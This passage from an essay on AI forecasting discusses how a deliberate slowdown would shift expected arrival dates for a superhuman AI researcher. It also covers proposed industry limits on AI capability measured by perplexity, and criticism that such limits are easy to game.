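| Anthropic: 40 years until robots are cost-competitive for 10% of job tasks | Robot prices follow their past trend, with no extra help from AI |

A deliberate slowdown could greatly affect the earliest dates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a Superhuman AI Researcher has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown long enough to delay it into 2028. The overall chance of arrival in 2027 is then 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, so it goes from likely to slightly less likely than not. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues made explicit that their dates assume progress as fast as is technically feasible.

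That assumption has become less reliable. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The suggested measure is perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss when the loss is in bits per token. A model with a loss of 3 has a perplexity of 8, which means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

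An agreement is still some way off. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic offered to collaborate, but argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable. He also argued that a limit based on it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Field and colleagues' participants had expected similar problems with fixed "red lines". One said that the more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. Another expected that checking whether companies obeyed would be "a nightmare".

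Some of the forecasters are trying to prevent the uninterrupted development that their forecasts assume. Lifland and colleagues published their November dates partly to argue for pausing or substantially slowing frontier development, and Christiano also wants a pause. If they succeed, 2027 could end without a Superhuman AI Researcher even if their technical reasoning was right.
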